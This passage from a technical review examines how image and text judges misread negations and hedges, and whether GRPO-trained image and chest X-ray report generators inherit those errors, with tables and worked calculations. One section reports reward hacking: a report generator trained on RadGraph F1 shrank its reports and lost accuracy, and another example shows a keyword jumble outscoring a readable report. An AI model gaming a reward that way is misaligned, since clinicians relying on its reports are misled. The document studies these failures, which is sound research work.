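To apply the formula to reports, software has to turn hedging phrases into probabilities, and readers disagree about what those probabilities should be. A reading that is 0.2 too high or too low adds 0.04 to the loss. A hedge still has a lower loss than a denial as long as the software reads it as less than 2p. If the probability of pneumonia is 0.4, any reading below 0.8 is good enough, so even a rough scale like the one for Lunguage would help.

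If a finding has a probability of 0.1, a hedge scores better than a denial only if the software reads the hedge as less than 0.2. Even if the software reads it as exactly 0.1, the expected loss is 0.09 for the hedge and 0.10 for the denial, which gives a generator little to learn from. But if the finding is a pneumothorax after a catheter placement, the doctor would want to know about that 10% chance. Developers could give such findings more weight, as RadRef does with findings relevant to the reason for the X-ray.

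A Brier score requires knowing whether the patient had pneumonia, which a hedged reference report doesn't settle. To find out, developers could ask a panel of radiologists or use a later CT scan. They could instead convert the wording of the reference report into a probability and penalize the squared difference between that and the generator's probability. The generator would then learn the average level of doubt that radiologists express about similar X-rays, including any tendency to hedge too much.

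### Judges that read uncertain wording

Most evidence on how judges respond to hedges comes from text alone. *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) tested five language models on answers to which GPT-4o had added phrases such as "I'm not sure". In one task, the judge saw a reference answer and decided whether another answer was correct. In the other, it chose between a correct and an incorrect answer. The first two numeric columns show how often each judge accepted GPT-4's correct answers, and the last two show how often it chose the correct answer over the incorrect one.

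| Judge | Accepted, plain | Accepted, doubt added | Chosen, both plain | Chosen, doubt added to the correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 95.0% | 47.8% | 77.0% | 46.8% |
| Llama-3-70B | 94.8% | 91.8% | 88.5% | 72.0% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 82.6% | 77.4% | 77.3% | 58.0% |
| GPT-4-turbo | 86.5% | 88.5% | 92.9% | 86.3% |
| GPT-4o | 92.7% | 73.7% | 93.3% | 88.3% |

Doubt lowered the score in nine of the ten comparisons. It barely affected people, whose accuracy on a sample of 100 questions was 87.3% for plain answers and 87.0% for answers with doubt added. The bias was large enough to reverse a comparison between two models. Llama-3-70B chose GPT-4o's answers over GPT-3.5-turbo's 58.6% of the time, but only 22.8% of the time when GPT-4o's answers expressed doubt.

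Newer reward models have a similar bias. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested five text reward models, four of them near the top of a current ranking. They added "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" to the start of some answers. All five models preferred a wrong answer stated directly to the same wrong answer with the hedge. When the correct answer contained the hedge, their accuracy at choosing it over a wrong one fell by an average of 22.6%.

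Fein and colleagues also built on a 2024 study in which Leng and colleagues attached confidence ratings to answers and recorded how reward models scored them. A good reward model should prefer "confidence: high" when the answer is correct and "confidence: low" when it is wrong. In Fein and colleagues' tests, the correlation between the preferred rating and correctness was at most 0.35.

The bias against hedges was fairly easy to reduce. Fein and colleagues found the average difference between a reward model's internal values for hedged and direct answers, then removed the direction of that difference from the values before the model computed its score. The models still preferred direct answers on questions they had ranked correctly, but now preferred hedged answers on those they had ranked wrongly. Average accuracy on a general benchmark stayed at 70.1%.

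Developers may also discourage hedges by accident. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) argues that a penalty on long answers removes hedges because they add words, but it does not test this directly. *BiasReducer* (2026) lists hedging and confidence among the features of an answer that can affect a reward model's score regardless of quality.

It is unclear how far these results apply to X-ray reports, because the tests have different goals. In the 2024 benchmark, a hedge doesn't change whether an answer is correct, so a perfect judge would ignore it. A judge of X-ray reports that did the same would treat "possible pneumonia" as "pneumonia". Fein and colleagues' standard is closer to what radiology needs, since it penalizes wrong answers less when they express doubt. But it still ranks a direct correct answer at least as high as a hedged one, which makes sense only if the answerer had good reason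 to be sure. When an X-ray leaves a 40% chance of pneumonia, a report that states pneumonia as fact is overconfident even if the patient turns out to have it.

There is very little evidence on judges of answers about images, and the most relevant experiment suggests the opposite. *Reducing Hallucinations in Multimodal LLMs with Modality-Aware Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) took 96 answers that LLaVA-1.5-7B gave about pictures and changed phrases such as "there is" to "there appears to be". Three language-model judges preferred the hedged wording. The researchers then trained LLaVA on pairs of answers labeled by such judges, after which it hedged 2.3 times as often and used "seems to be" 4.1 times as often.

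This doesn't show that judges favor hedged answers in general. The altered answers also began with phrases such as "Based on the visual information in the image", which may explain the preference. "There appears to be" is also a much weaker hedge than "I'm not entirely sure". The answers came from MMHal-Bench, whose original procedure gives the judge a text description of the picture, so the experiment may not have tested judges that take images as input.

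Other work on image-reading judges has mostly not studied hedging. *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (2026) covers overreliance on language and a preference for informative answers in its review of known biases, but not hedging. In *UR2-MLLM*, Chen, Yu and colleagues (2026) do connect hedges to images by training a report generator to re-examine the part of an X-ray it is uncertain about. One of their rewards uses BioMedCLIP to measure how well that part matches the next sentence generated, but this reward doesn't test whether the doubt was justified. No published experiment seems to have given a judge an X-ray and two reports that differ only in a hedge.

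## The argument that a generator inherits its judge's errors

A judge that misreads "without" gives a bad score. Whether a generator trained on that score also learns to misread "without" is a separate question. The argument that it does has five premises:

1. The judge misreads polarity or hedges.
2. The training material contains negations or hedges.
3. The outputs that the generator produces for one input differ on the point.
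4. Because of the misreading, correct outputs get the same reward as wrong ones, or a lower one.
5. Nothing else in training corrects the error.

The conclusion depends on the fourth premise. If correct outputs get a lower reward than incorrect ones, training makes the generator worse, and the generator fully inherits the error. If the rewards are equal, training fails to fix a mistake the generator already makes.

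### Whether the error comes up in training

The tests of CLIP, PickScore and ImageReward support the first premise well. The premise is much weaker for a large question-answering judge that is given separate, positively worded questions, so the argument may fail for that kind of judge.

The second premise often fails for image generators. Liu and colleagues built the prompts for two of their three training tasks from templates. One set specified numbers, colors and positions of objects, such as "a photo of a bench left of a bear", and the other specified a sign with a given text. Neither template contains a negation, so no judge could misread one. *Pref-GRPO* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) used 5,000 prompts that a language model wrote to cover 27 skills, including negation, so some of the prompts presumably contain it.

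A generator might still get worse at negation if its training included no negated prompts. If training rewards it for drawing every object a prompt names, it may learn to respond more strongly to a word like "lamp", even after "no". This is a guess about how the training generalizes, and it applies even if the judge makes no errors.

For radiology reports, the premise is almost always true. The input is an X-ray, which contains no words, but the reference report and the generated report both contain many statements that a finding is absent.

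### Whether the outputs differ

The third premise fails whenever all the pictures in a group have a lamp, or none do. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, calculate how often this happens. If each of G pictures contains a lamp with probability p, the chance that they all agree is

p^G + (1 − p)^G.

| Share of pictures with a lamp | Groups of 8 that all agree | Groups of 24 that all agree |
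|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.8% | less than 0.1% |
| 90% | 43% | 8% |
| 99% | 92% | 79% |

Bay and Yearick applied the formula to a large collection of mathematics problems and found that 44% of groups of eight would contain only right or only wrong answers.

Such groups protect the generator from a bad judge, but a generator that draws the lamp 99% of the time also gets the fewest chances to learn from a good judge, even though it has the most to learn. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Mroueh, 2025) proves that in an idealized form of GRPO, an outcome with a starting probability of zero stays at zero. In a small experiment, a language model's success on problems it never solved at the start hardly improved during training.

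X-ray reports show a similar pattern. In *Rethinking the Efficiency and Effectiveness of Reinforcement Learning for Radiology Report Generation*, Lu, Yuan and colleagues (2026) rewarded reports for agreeing with the reference on CheXbert's labels. In 35.5% of the groups, all the reports earned the same reward, even though one may have denied a pneumothorax while another didn't mention it.

### From scores to advantages

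When the outputs do differ, GRPO gives each one an advantage:

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation.

A positive advantage makes an output more likely and a negative one makes it less likely.

Suppose that a generator draws eight pictures for "a desk without a lamp", and the judge scores the five with a lamp at 0.30 and the three without one at 0.27. Subtracting the mean (0.28875) and dividing by the standard deviation (0.01452) gives advantages of +0.77 for the pictures with a lamp and −1.29 for the correct ones.

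If the correct pictures score 0.297 instead, the gap is ten times smaller. The distances from the mean and the standard deviation both shrink by a factor of ten, so the advantages stay the same. Mroueh's formula for rewards with two possible values shows why. If a share p of the group gets the higher reward, the advantages are

+√((1 − p)/p) and −√(p/(1 − p)).

The size of the gap doesn't appear in either expression. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) points out that when a group has only two outputs, the only information left is which one scored higher.

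| Judge | Score with a lamp (5 pictures) | Score without (3 pictures) | Advantage with a lamp | Advantage without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inverted | 0.300 | 0.270 | +0.77 | −1.29 |
| Inverted, small gap | 0.300 | 0.297 | +0.77 | −1.29 |
| Indifferent | 0.300 | 0.300 | 0 | 0 |
| Correct | 0.270 | 0.300 | −0.77 | +1.29 |

The indifferent judge gives every picture the same score, so the standard deviation is zero, and developers usually add a tiny constant to it to avoid dividing zero by zero. The advantages are then zero, so training doesn't change the generator's behavior. If it drew a lamp in five of eight pictures before training, it will continue to do so.

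The inverted judge penalizes each correct picture more heavily as correct pictures become rarer. When seven of the eight pictures have a lamp, each of those seven gets an advantage of +0.38 and the lamp-free picture gets −2.65. Once the last correct picture disappears, all the pictures in a group get the same score, and even a perfect judge could no longer bring correct pictures back. With a correct judge, the same arithmetic favors rare correct pictures, so a single lamp-free picture among eight would get +2.65.

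### How much a small gap matters in practice

The example assumes that the pictures differ only in the lamp. Real pictures also differ in sharpness, color and composition, which affect the score too. Suppose these other differences vary the score with a standard deviation of 0.03 and are unrelated to the lamp. The average advantages then shrink to about +0.34 and −0.56 with a gap of 0.03, and to about +0.04 and −0.06 with a gap of 0.003. A small error has its full effect only when the pictures differ in little else, although a weak effect in the same direction can still add up over thousands of groups.

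These other differences can also turn an indifferent judge into an inverted one. If the judge gives higher rewards to pictures with warm light, and pictures with a lamp tend to have warmer light, then pictures with a lamp will get higher rewards on average, even though the lamp itself doesn't affect the score.

Wang and colleagues call the effect of dividing by a small spread an "illusory advantage". They found that HPSv2 and another judge, UnifiedReward, often gave similar pictures nearly the same score, and they blame the division for the unnatural colors that developed during training. Because of the division, a tiny gap between scores leads to an update about as large as a big gap would, which is a problem if the tiny gap is an error. Wang and colleagues overstate the effect when they write that the update grows as the spread shrinks, because the distances from the mean shrink too.

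Some developers skip the division. In the example, the advantages would then be +0.011 and −0.019, and they would shrink in proportion to the gap. *Part I* (2025), a study of training methods for language models, found that skipping the division made training more stable when rewards were tightly clustered and made little difference when they were spread out. But the signs of the advantages don't change, so training with an inverted judge still pushes the generator toward the lamp.

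The remedy proposed by Wang and colleagues doesn't change the signs of the advantages either. A judge compares the pictures in pairs, and each picture's share of wins becomes its reward. If the judge always picks the lamp, and pictures of the same kind split their wins evenly, each picture with a lamp wins five of its seven comparisons and each correct picture wins one. Because there are still only two reward values, the advantages are again +0.77 and −1.29. Comparing pairs can reduce the influence of random score differences, but it can't correct a ranking that is consistently wrong.

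### Many mistakes, but the right direction

A judge can make many mistakes and still train a generator in the right direction. If the judge only accepts or rejects pictures, correct pictures get a higher advantage on average as long as the judge accepts a larger share of them than of wrong pictures. The difference between these two acceptance rates is the Youden index from the checklist experiment.

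In the tests by Elfatairy and colleagues, Qwen2.5-VL-7B accepted only 26.4% of the correct pictures when the questions were negated, but it accepted just 4.4% of the wrong ones, so its index is +22 points. A generator trained on its verdicts should slowly learn to follow negated prompts, even though most correct pictures go unrewarded. These figures are averages over many statements, and the index could be negative for some kinds of negation.

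What the generator learns depends on the pattern of the judge's errors as well as their rate. Random errors mostly slow training, while a consistent preference for the wrong output trains the generator toward that output.

When a reward scores two habits equally, the generator's behavior is also less stable than the formula suggests. The reward that Vosoughi and colleagues used for checklists gave the same score for omitting a finding as for marking it absent, and their three training runs drifted apart in how many findings the model listed. Chance or some other part of the reward can then determine which habit the generator learns.

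### Denials that earn nothing

A reward can ignore denials even if the software reads every word correctly. Many report rewards count only positive labels, which mark findings that the report affirms. An F1 score over such labels, like the one Lu and colleagues use, gives no credit for a correct denial. CheXbert's labels include "No Finding", so a report on a normal X-ray can get a perfect score without any denials.

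The labeler's mistakes can turn this indifference into a small penalty for denials. If the labeler labels one denial in a hundred as an affirmation, each denial carries a slight risk and earns no reward, so the generator scores best by leaving denials out.

*RadHiera* (Du, Yang and Li, 2025) proposes a more elaborate reward, the sum of three terms, for a generator that writes both the findings section and the impression. A base term compares the whole report with the reference in wording and clinical content. An impression term compares the positive labels of the generated and reference impressions and gives dangerous conditions a larger weight, w. A consistency term checks whether the findings section supports the impression.

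For each condition, the impression term adds w if both impressions affirm it and subtracts w if only one does:

| Reference impression | Generated: "Pneumothorax" | Generated: "No pneumothorax" | Generated: no mention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumothorax present | +w | −w | −w |
| Pneumothorax absent | −w | 0 | 0 |

The last two columns are identical. A correct denial scores no higher than saying nothing, and a false denial scores no lower than an omission, although the false denial could mislead a doctor far more.

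The table also implies a rule for doubtful cases. If the probability that the reference affirms the condition is p, affirming it earns (2p − 1)w on average and not affirming it earns −pw, so affirming is better whenever p is above one third. If p is 0.4 for a pneumothorax, the generator earns the most on average by stating it as a fact. The labels have only two values, so a hedge has to count as either affirming the condition or not affirming it.

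The consistency term equals 1 if every positive label in the impression also appears in the findings section, and 0 otherwise. An impression with no positive labels always scores 1, because the empty set is a subset of every set. This is reasonable for a normal X-ray, but the term is also 1 when the findings section reports "Small left effusion" and the impression contradicts it with "No effusion".

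This loophole doesn't make an empty impression the best choice overall. When the patient is ill, the impression term subtracts w for every condition left out, and the base term also compares the report with the reference. GRPO limits the effect further because it subtracts the mean reward. Du and colleagues generate four reports for each X-ray, and if all four pass the consistency check, the 1 added to each reward cancels out.

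Du and colleagues' results don't suggest that the generator exploited the loophole on a large scale. On MIMIC reports, F1 for the impression rose from 0.332 to 0.394 after reinforcement learning, which would be unlikely if the generator had stopped reporting disease. The share of consistent reports rose from 74.7% to 85.1%, but they measure consistency with the same subset check, which misses impressions that wrongly deny a finding. Consistency fell to 78.9% when the impression term was removed, but only to 82.1% when the consistency term itself was removed.

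### The penalty for drifting

The fifth premise is that nothing else in training corrects the error. One thing that might correct it is the penalty many developers add for drifting from the starting model. This penalty is the distance the generator's output probabilities have moved, multiplied by a coefficient β, and it is subtracted from the training objective.

This penalty can slow the damage, but it pulls the generator toward its old behavior, which isn't necessarily correct. If the starting model drew a lamp in five of eight pictures, the penalty pulls the generator back toward that rate. Mroueh proves that, in the idealized form of GRPO, the rewarded outcome ends up more likely than it was at the start for any value of β. The proof is about rewarding correct answers, but the mathematics is the same if the judge rewards lamps. If 62.5% of pictures have a lamp at the start, the formula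 gives about 72% when β is 5 and nearly 100% when β is 1. Gundersen and colleagues use a β of 0.01 for their report generator. The calculation leaves out the limits that real training places on each update, so it is only a rough guide.

Liu and colleagues' generator improved its accuracy on counts, colors and positions from 63% to 95% both with and without a penalty. Image quality fell sharply without the penalty, but a well-chosen one preserved it. A penalty that allows the generator to learn this much correct behavior probably also allows it to learn a wrong preference.

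*Coefficients-Preserving Sampling for Reinforcement Learning with Flow Matching* (2025) omits the penalty from most experiments because it slows training, and *GRPO-Guard* (2025) also does without it.

### Mixed rewards

Adding a second judge can correct the error if that judge gets polarity right and its score carries enough weight. Suppose the first judge scores the three pictures without a lamp 0.03 lower than the others, and an object detector adds a bonus to each of those three. A bonus of 0.02 is too small to change the advantages, which remain +0.77 with a lamp and −1.29 without. A bonus of 0.04 reverses them to −0.77 and +1.29. In this simple case, the judge with the larger score gap determines the advantages.

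*Question-Specific Knowledge Graphs for Efficient Visual Reasoning* (2026) describes how the reward with the largest scale dominates when developers add rewards before normalizing them. *GDPO* (2026) avoids this by normalizing each reward separately before adding them, but this can also weaken a useful correction. In the lamp example, the inverted judge gives +0.77 and −1.29, while the detector gives −0.77 and +1.29. With equal weights, they cancel, and the generator learns nothing about lamps. For the correction to have an effect, the developer would have to give the detector a larger weight.

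A second judge doesn't help if it has the same blind spot as the first. Wang and colleagues found that adding CLIP to HPSv2 reduced the unnatural colors but didn't eliminate them. CLIP is a poor choice for correcting a misread "without", however, because it shares that blind spot.

### Reference reports that contain denials

For report generators, the best objection is that radiologists routinely write denials, so a reward that compares generated reports with theirs can give credit for denials. *Interleaving anatomical inspection and diagnostic reasoning for explainable radiology report generation* includes a RadGraph reward, which rises when the generated and reference reports both deny an effusion, so omitting the denial lowers the reward.

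But this reward favors the denials that radiologists usually write, whether or not they are true of the X-ray. Suppose the generated report contains P items, the reference contains R, and M of them match. The F1 score is

F1 = 2M / (P + R).

Adding one more item raises the expected score if its chance of matching is greater than half the current F1. Gundersen and colleagues' best generators have a RadGraph F1 of about 0.26, so an extra denial would raise the expected score if its chance of matching were above 13%. "No pneumothorax" is so common that it could often pass this threshold without any information from the image.

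If the X-ray shows a pneumothorax, a false denial lowers the score only as much as any other unmatched item, such as a true denial that the radiologist left out. A report that correctly affirms the pneumothorax would score higher than a report with either denial. But GRPO can reward such a report only if the generator produces one, and for a rare finding, all eight candidates may contain the usual denial.

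## What generators trained on such rewards do

A direct test would train two copies of one generator on rewards that differ only in how they treat negation, then compare the copies on negated prompts. If the copy whose reward handled negation worse drew more of the excluded objects, that would be evidence that generators inherit the blind spot from their rewards. The results below are less direct. Benchmarks of finished image generators measure how often a generator disobeys a negation, but not whether its reward caused the failures. Studies of report generators do compare rewards, but those rewards differ in much more than their treatment of negation.

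### How much a negation changes the picture

Elfatairy and colleagues tested eleven image generators, as well as judges, on NegT2IBench. Each generator produced four pictures for each of 4,800 prompts, and the benchmark's detector-based evaluator scored them. Nine of the eleven did worse on prompts with one negated statement ("a non-red cup") than on prompts with one positive statement ("a red cup"). Of the 280,067 statements that the pictures didn't match, 41.5% were negated statements whose forbidden color, material or relation appeared in the picture. When a prompt contained one statement of each kind, the negated one caused 43% of the failures and the positive one 26%, so prompt length alone can't explain the difference.

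The size of the drop is hard to interpret. A generator that ignored "non-" would draw the same pictures for both prompts. The evaluator accepts "non-red" only where it would have rejected "red", so if this generator got "a red cup" right 70% of the time, it could score at most 30% on "a non-red cup". The last column of the table gives this ceiling, which is 100% minus the score for positive statements and assumes that the two sets of prompts are otherwise equally hard.

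| Generator | One positive statement | One negated statement | Ceiling if it ignored the negation |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX.2-dev | 76.3% | 42.6% | 23.7% |
| FLUX.2-klein-9B | 72.8% | 29.0% | 27.2% |
| Qwen-Image | 67.5% | 35.2% | 32.5% |
| BLIP3-o NEXT | 67.2% | 48.7% | 32.8% |
| HunyuanImage-2.1 | 66.2% | 44.7% | 33.8% |
| Z-Image-Turbo | 63.7% | 31.4% | 36.3% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | 57.9% | 47.5% | 42.1% |
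| Janus-Pro-7B | 55.2% | 54.8% | 44.8% |
| HiDream-I1 | 54.8% | 43.9% | 45.2% |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 36.1% | 44.1% | 63.9% |

Five generators clearly score above the ceiling: FLUX.2-dev, BLIP3-o NEXT, HunyuanImage-2.1, Janus-Pro-7B and Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large. The negation must therefore have had some effect on their pictures. Qwen-Image and FLUX.2-klein-9B score so close to the ceiling that chance could explain the difference. The other three score below it, but this proves little about how they handle negation, because a picture also fails if it leaves out an object or shows too many.

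FLUX.2-dev loses 33.7 points on negated statements and Janus-Pro-7B only 0.4, yet FLUX.2-dev exceeds its ceiling, the highest score possible for a generator that ignores the negation, by more. The same pattern appears across kinds of statement. Accuracy on color falls the most, from 85.0% to 31.3%, but stays above its ceiling of 15.0%. Accuracy on whether two objects are near each other or far apart barely changes, from 45.8% to 43.2%, but is below its ceiling of 54.2%. So the generators respond at least a little to "non-red", but there is no sign that they respond to "not far from".

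These generators differ in size, data and training, so their scores can't isolate the effect of a reward. One of them suggests that the problem can arise without reward training. The tested version of BLIP3-o NEXT is labeled "SFT" (supervised fine-tuning, which means training on examples instead of on a reward). It has the best overall score of the eleven, but its accuracy still falls by 18.5 points on negated statements.

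### Why inversion is so rare

*T2I Models Rarely Invert Negation but Often Fail to Suppress Negated Concepts* (Gautam, Bharati and colleagues, 2026) compares pictures generated from about 152,000 pairs of prompts. For example, one prompt might place an ambulance on a road, and the other might say there is no ambulance. Three vision models rated how clearly each picture showed the ambulance, from 0 to 1. The benchmark, T2I-NSI, takes the median rating for the positive prompt minus the median rating for the negated one. A generator that always followed the prompts would score 1, and one that ignored the negation would score about 0.

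Three open generators scored between 0.020 and 0.038. On smaller samples, GPT-Image-1.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash Image both scored about 0.09. These figures are low partly because the vision models' ratings barely differ between the two pictures. CLIP's average rating changed by at most 0.004, even though it was only checking for an ambulance and its text did not include the word "no".

The human ratings are easier to trust. Nine people who did not see the prompts judged pictures from FLUX.2-klein-9B and a later version of Qwen-Image. The forbidden thing was still visible in 87.3% of the pictures for negated prompts. The benchmark counts a pair as a success if the thing appears clearly under the positive prompt and leaves little or no trace under the negated one. The generators succeeded on 6.2% of the pairs. On NegT2IBench, FLUX.2-klein-9B and an earlier version of Qwen-Image also scored only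 slightly above the highest score a generator could get while ignoring negation.

Inversion means the ambulance appears when the prompt rules it out and is missing when the prompt asks for it. The human raters found this in only 3 of 600 cases, and it occurred in almost none of the more than 450,000 cases labelled automatically.

This doesn't count against inheritance. An inverted judge gives pictures with a lamp the higher score for both "a desk without a lamp" and "a desk with a lamp". A generator trained on it would draw lamps for both prompts, and T2I-NSI would label the lamp "always present", which is the failure people saw most often. But a generator that never learned what "without" means would produce the same pictures, so the result is also consistent with much simpler explanations.

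FLUX.2-klein-9B's score also varied with the wording of the negation. It was 0.058 when the prompt used an opposite, such as "dirty" for "clean", 0.029 for a prefix, as in "unlit", and 0.027 for words such as "no" and "not". Unlike "no streetlights", which mentions only the thing to leave out, an opposite describes something the generator can draw.

### Judges that score the unwanted object higher

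In *When Chekhov's Gun Fires Anyway*, Huang, Kim and colleagues (2026) studied a broader problem they call over-realization, in which a generator draws something merely because the prompt mentions it. A prompt may mention something that should not be drawn because it is negated, exists only in someone's thoughts, is part of a comparison ("as fierce as a tiger") or is hidden from view. The eight generators tested over-realized in 41% to 73% of their pictures. For the last three kinds of prompt, the researchers kept only those on which a Gemini generator had already failed, which favors failure. The negated prompts came from templates, and on these the three proprietary generators drew the forbidden object in at most 12% of pictures, while the five open ones drew it in 34% to 64%.

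Huang and colleagues also scored the pictures with common judges. The table gives the average scores for negated prompts. Each judge has its own scale, so scores can only be compared within a row.

| Judge | Forbidden object shown | Forbidden object left out |
|---|---|---|
| CLIPScore | 0.72 | 0.66 |
| PickScore | 22.9 | 22.9 |
| HPSv2 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| VQAScore | 0.32 | 0.85 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 3.0 | 8.8 |

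On average, CLIPScore gives higher scores to pictures that violate the negation than to pictures that obey it, PickScore and HPSv2 score the two groups about equally, and VQAScore gives higher scores to the pictures that obey it. VQAScore did poorly on NegT2IBench, where it marked most of the obeyed negations as violations. The prompts here forbid whole objects, such as a horse in a bathroom, which are probably easier to check than colors and positions. Claude Opus 5 has an unfair advantage in this table because it also supplied the labels used to sort the pictures into the two columns.

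These averages mix different prompts and generators. A second comparison, by Huang and colleagues, is closer to what happens in GRPO. It used pairs of pictures from the same generator and prompt, only one of which over-realized. CLIPScore, PickScore and HPSv2 each scored the over-realized picture higher in 64% to 66% of the pairs. In a GRPO group of two, that picture would get the positive advantage about two-thirds of the time.

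The pairs cover all four situations, though, and the tied averages for PickScore and HPSv2 suggest that negation contributes less to their figure than the other situations do. This is still better evidence than captions and photographs can give, because it shows three judges rewarding the wrong output among pictures that a generator produced. It supports the first and fourth premises of the argument, but it supports the conclusion only indirectly, because nobody trained a generator on these scores.

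### Other reasons to draw the lamp

Huang and colleagues tested whether generators draw unwanted objects simply because those objects are common in the scene, as lamps are on desks. When they replaced the unwanted object in each prompt with a blank, it appeared in at most 9% of the pictures, and in under 5% for the open generators. For these prompts, then, mentioning the object causes it to appear. Association could matter more for common pairings, such as a lamp on a desk, than for unusual ones, such as a horse in a bathroom.

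Captions are a better explanation. Image generators learn from captioned pictures, and people mostly caption what a picture shows, so a generator can do well in training by drawing everything the text names. Results on prompts with comparisons fit this explanation. The eight generators drew the thing named as a comparison, such as the tiger, in 32% to 62% of pictures, although these prompts contain no negation for a judge to misread.

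Huang and colleagues measured how much attention the image-drawing part of three open generators gives each word in a prompt. The word for an unwanted object received 83% to 90% as much attention as it did in a matching prompt that asked for the object. Words such as "no", "imagines" and "like" received only 60% to 76% as much as an ordinary word. The generators drew unwanted objects more often when those objects received more attention, but this correlation doesn't establish which causes the other.

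Stable Diffusion 1.5 uses CLIP's text encoder to turn prompts into vectors, so it could inherit CLIP's weakness with negation even without training on a reward. When Elfatairy and colleagues replaced that encoder with NegationCLIP's, overall accuracy rose from 14.5% to 14.9%, but such scores vary by about 0.7 points by chance. The two runs also used different guidance scales, which set how strongly the prompt steers the picture, so the comparison doesn't isolate the encoder's effect.

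The same text encoder helped the generator GALIP much more in Kazemi Ranjbar and colleagues' experiment, where the task was to leave out whole objects. A better encoder can evidently help some generators, but not one that can't use the extra information.

Prompt rewriting complicates comparisons between generators. GPT-Image-1.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash Image, the two best performers on T2I-NSI, rewrite the user's prompt before generating an image. Huang and colleagues gave open generators prompts from two public rewriters. Ideogram's rewriter usually deleted the unwanted object from the prompt, and the generators then showed it in at most 11% of pictures for negated prompts. Qwen-Image's rewriter tended to state explicitly that the object was absent, and Qwen-Image's failure rate rose from 64% to 81%. The proprietary generators may do better because a language model removes the unwanted object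 from the prompt, rather than because they were better trained.

There are so many possible causes that scores for finished generators can't show how much a reward contributed. Comparing one generator before and after reward training would help. Suitable prompts already exist in two general benchmarks, GenAI-Bench and UniGenBench++, which Elfatairy and colleagues note include negation as a category.

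### One report generator, four rewards

Report generators allow a cleaner comparison because Gundersen and colleagues trained the same chest X-ray model, RadVLM, with GRPO on four different rewards. GLEU, like BLEU, counts runs of words that two texts share.

| Reward | CheXbert F1 | RadGraph F1 | GREEN | Average length in characters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before GRPO) | 49.0 | 19.0 | 29.1 | 207 |
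| RadCliQ | 57.0 | 25.8 | 32.7 | 171 |
| BERTScore | 56.5 | 23.9 | 33.1 | 206 |
| GLEU | 56.0 | 25.3 | 33.7 | 209 |
| RadGraph F1 | 34.1 | 20.1 | 23.5 | 93 |

RadGraph F1 was by far the worst reward, although RadGraph assigns a status to every finding and so represents denials better than the other scores do. Reports shrank to less than half their length, and CheXbert F1 fell by 14.9 points. Even RadGraph F1 ended up lower than with any other reward, perhaps partly because Gundersen and colleagues trained on a "complete" version of the score but reported a "partial" one.

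They call this reward hacking. The table doesn't show which statements disappeared. A stock normal report such as "The heart size is normal. The lungs are clear. No pleural effusion or pneumothorax." has 83 characters, so it would fit within the new average length, as would a bare list of abnormal findings. The lower CheXbert F1 shows that the reports became less accurate about which findings were present, but either kind of short report could have caused that. This result is direct evidence that a reward can damage a generator, but the damage came from a flaw other than misreading "no".

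The BERTScore run is more informative about whether generators inherit their reward's blind spots. BERTScore fell by only 0.02 when Sharma and colleagues inserted several errors, many of them reversed negations, into CT reports. Yet training on BERTScore raised CheXbert F1 by 7.5 points, and CheXbert played no part in the reward, so this isn't a result of training on the test. The gain suggests that the generator didn't simply inherit BERTScore's blind spot, since that should have filled its reports with reversed findings.

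Reversing a finding barely changes a report's BERTScore, but the metric doesn't score wrong findings above correct ones. It compares each report with a radiologist's, which gets most findings right, so a report that closely matches the radiologist's wording will usually also match the denials. The result shows that a reward with a severe blind spot can still improve the reports overall, but not that reversed findings became rarer, since gains on other findings could hide them.

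### Crude rewards and keyword lists

In *REVA-PO*, Guo, Tahir and Wang (2026) trained a report generator using BLEU-4 as the reward, which counts shared runs of up to four words. The generator's F1 on the CheXpert labeler's findings rose from 0.474 to 0.506. One advantage of BLEU-4 over scores that count single words is that the three-word run "no pleural effusion" matches only if "no" comes directly before "pleural effusion".

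They also compared BLEU-4, the crude reward, with CheXpert F1, which checks the findings. For each of 2,130 X-rays, the generator wrote four reports, and they computed each report's advantage under both rewards. The two advantages had the same sign for 75.6% of the reports before training and 80.5% after, so BLEU-4 would have pushed most reports in the same direction as CheXpert F1.

We can learn little about denials or hedges from either figure, because the researchers calculated CheXpert F1 by counting a finding as 1 if the report affirmed it and as 0 if the report denied it, hedged it or left it out. This F1 shares the reward's blind spot, so it wouldn't change if training turned "possible pneumonia" into "no pneumonia" or deleted every "no pneumothorax".

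Guo and colleagues rejected RadGraph F1 as a reward because it can favor nonsense. In their example, the reference report describes clear lungs, no effusion or pneumonia, a normal heart and intact bones. A readable report with the same content scores 0.500, while a jumble of keywords including "pneumonia no no no effusion effusion no" scores 0.750. BLEU ranks the two correctly, giving the readable report 0.167 and the jumble 0.029.

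The jumble is an illustration, not the output of a generator trained on RadGraph F1. When Guo and colleagues did train on that reward, the reports didn't collapse, and CheXpert F1 rose slightly, from 0.474 to 0.480. Differences in training may explain why the RadVLM result was different. Guo and colleagues usually set the penalty for drifting from the reference model about ten times as high as it was for RadVLM. Every three epochs (passes through the training data), they also returned the generator to the version with the best validation score. That score combined several text measures, so a version that wrote keyword lists was unlikely to be selected.

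They also removed reports of fewer than 30 tokens (words or parts of words) from the data for this stage, because they considered such reports too simple to learn from. This would exclude "No acute cardiopulmonary process", the most common complete report in the MIMIC collection. The filter leaves a generator with fewer normal X-rays to train on, whichever reward is used.

### When only affirmed findings count

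Lu and colleagues trained their generator on an F1 score over CheXbert's labels, which gives no credit for correctly reporting that a finding is absent. They also tried adding BLEU-2, which counts shared words and word pairs, either from the start of training or in a second phase.

| Training | Precision | Recall | F1 | BLEU-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reward training | 0.441 | 0.386 | 0.385 | 0.094 |
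| F1 only | 0.486 | 0.617 | 0.514 | 0.046 |
| F1 and BLEU-2 from the start | 0.481 | 0.615 | 0.510 | 0.081 |
| F1 first, BLEU-2 added later | 0.493 | 0.614 | 0.516 | 0.097 |

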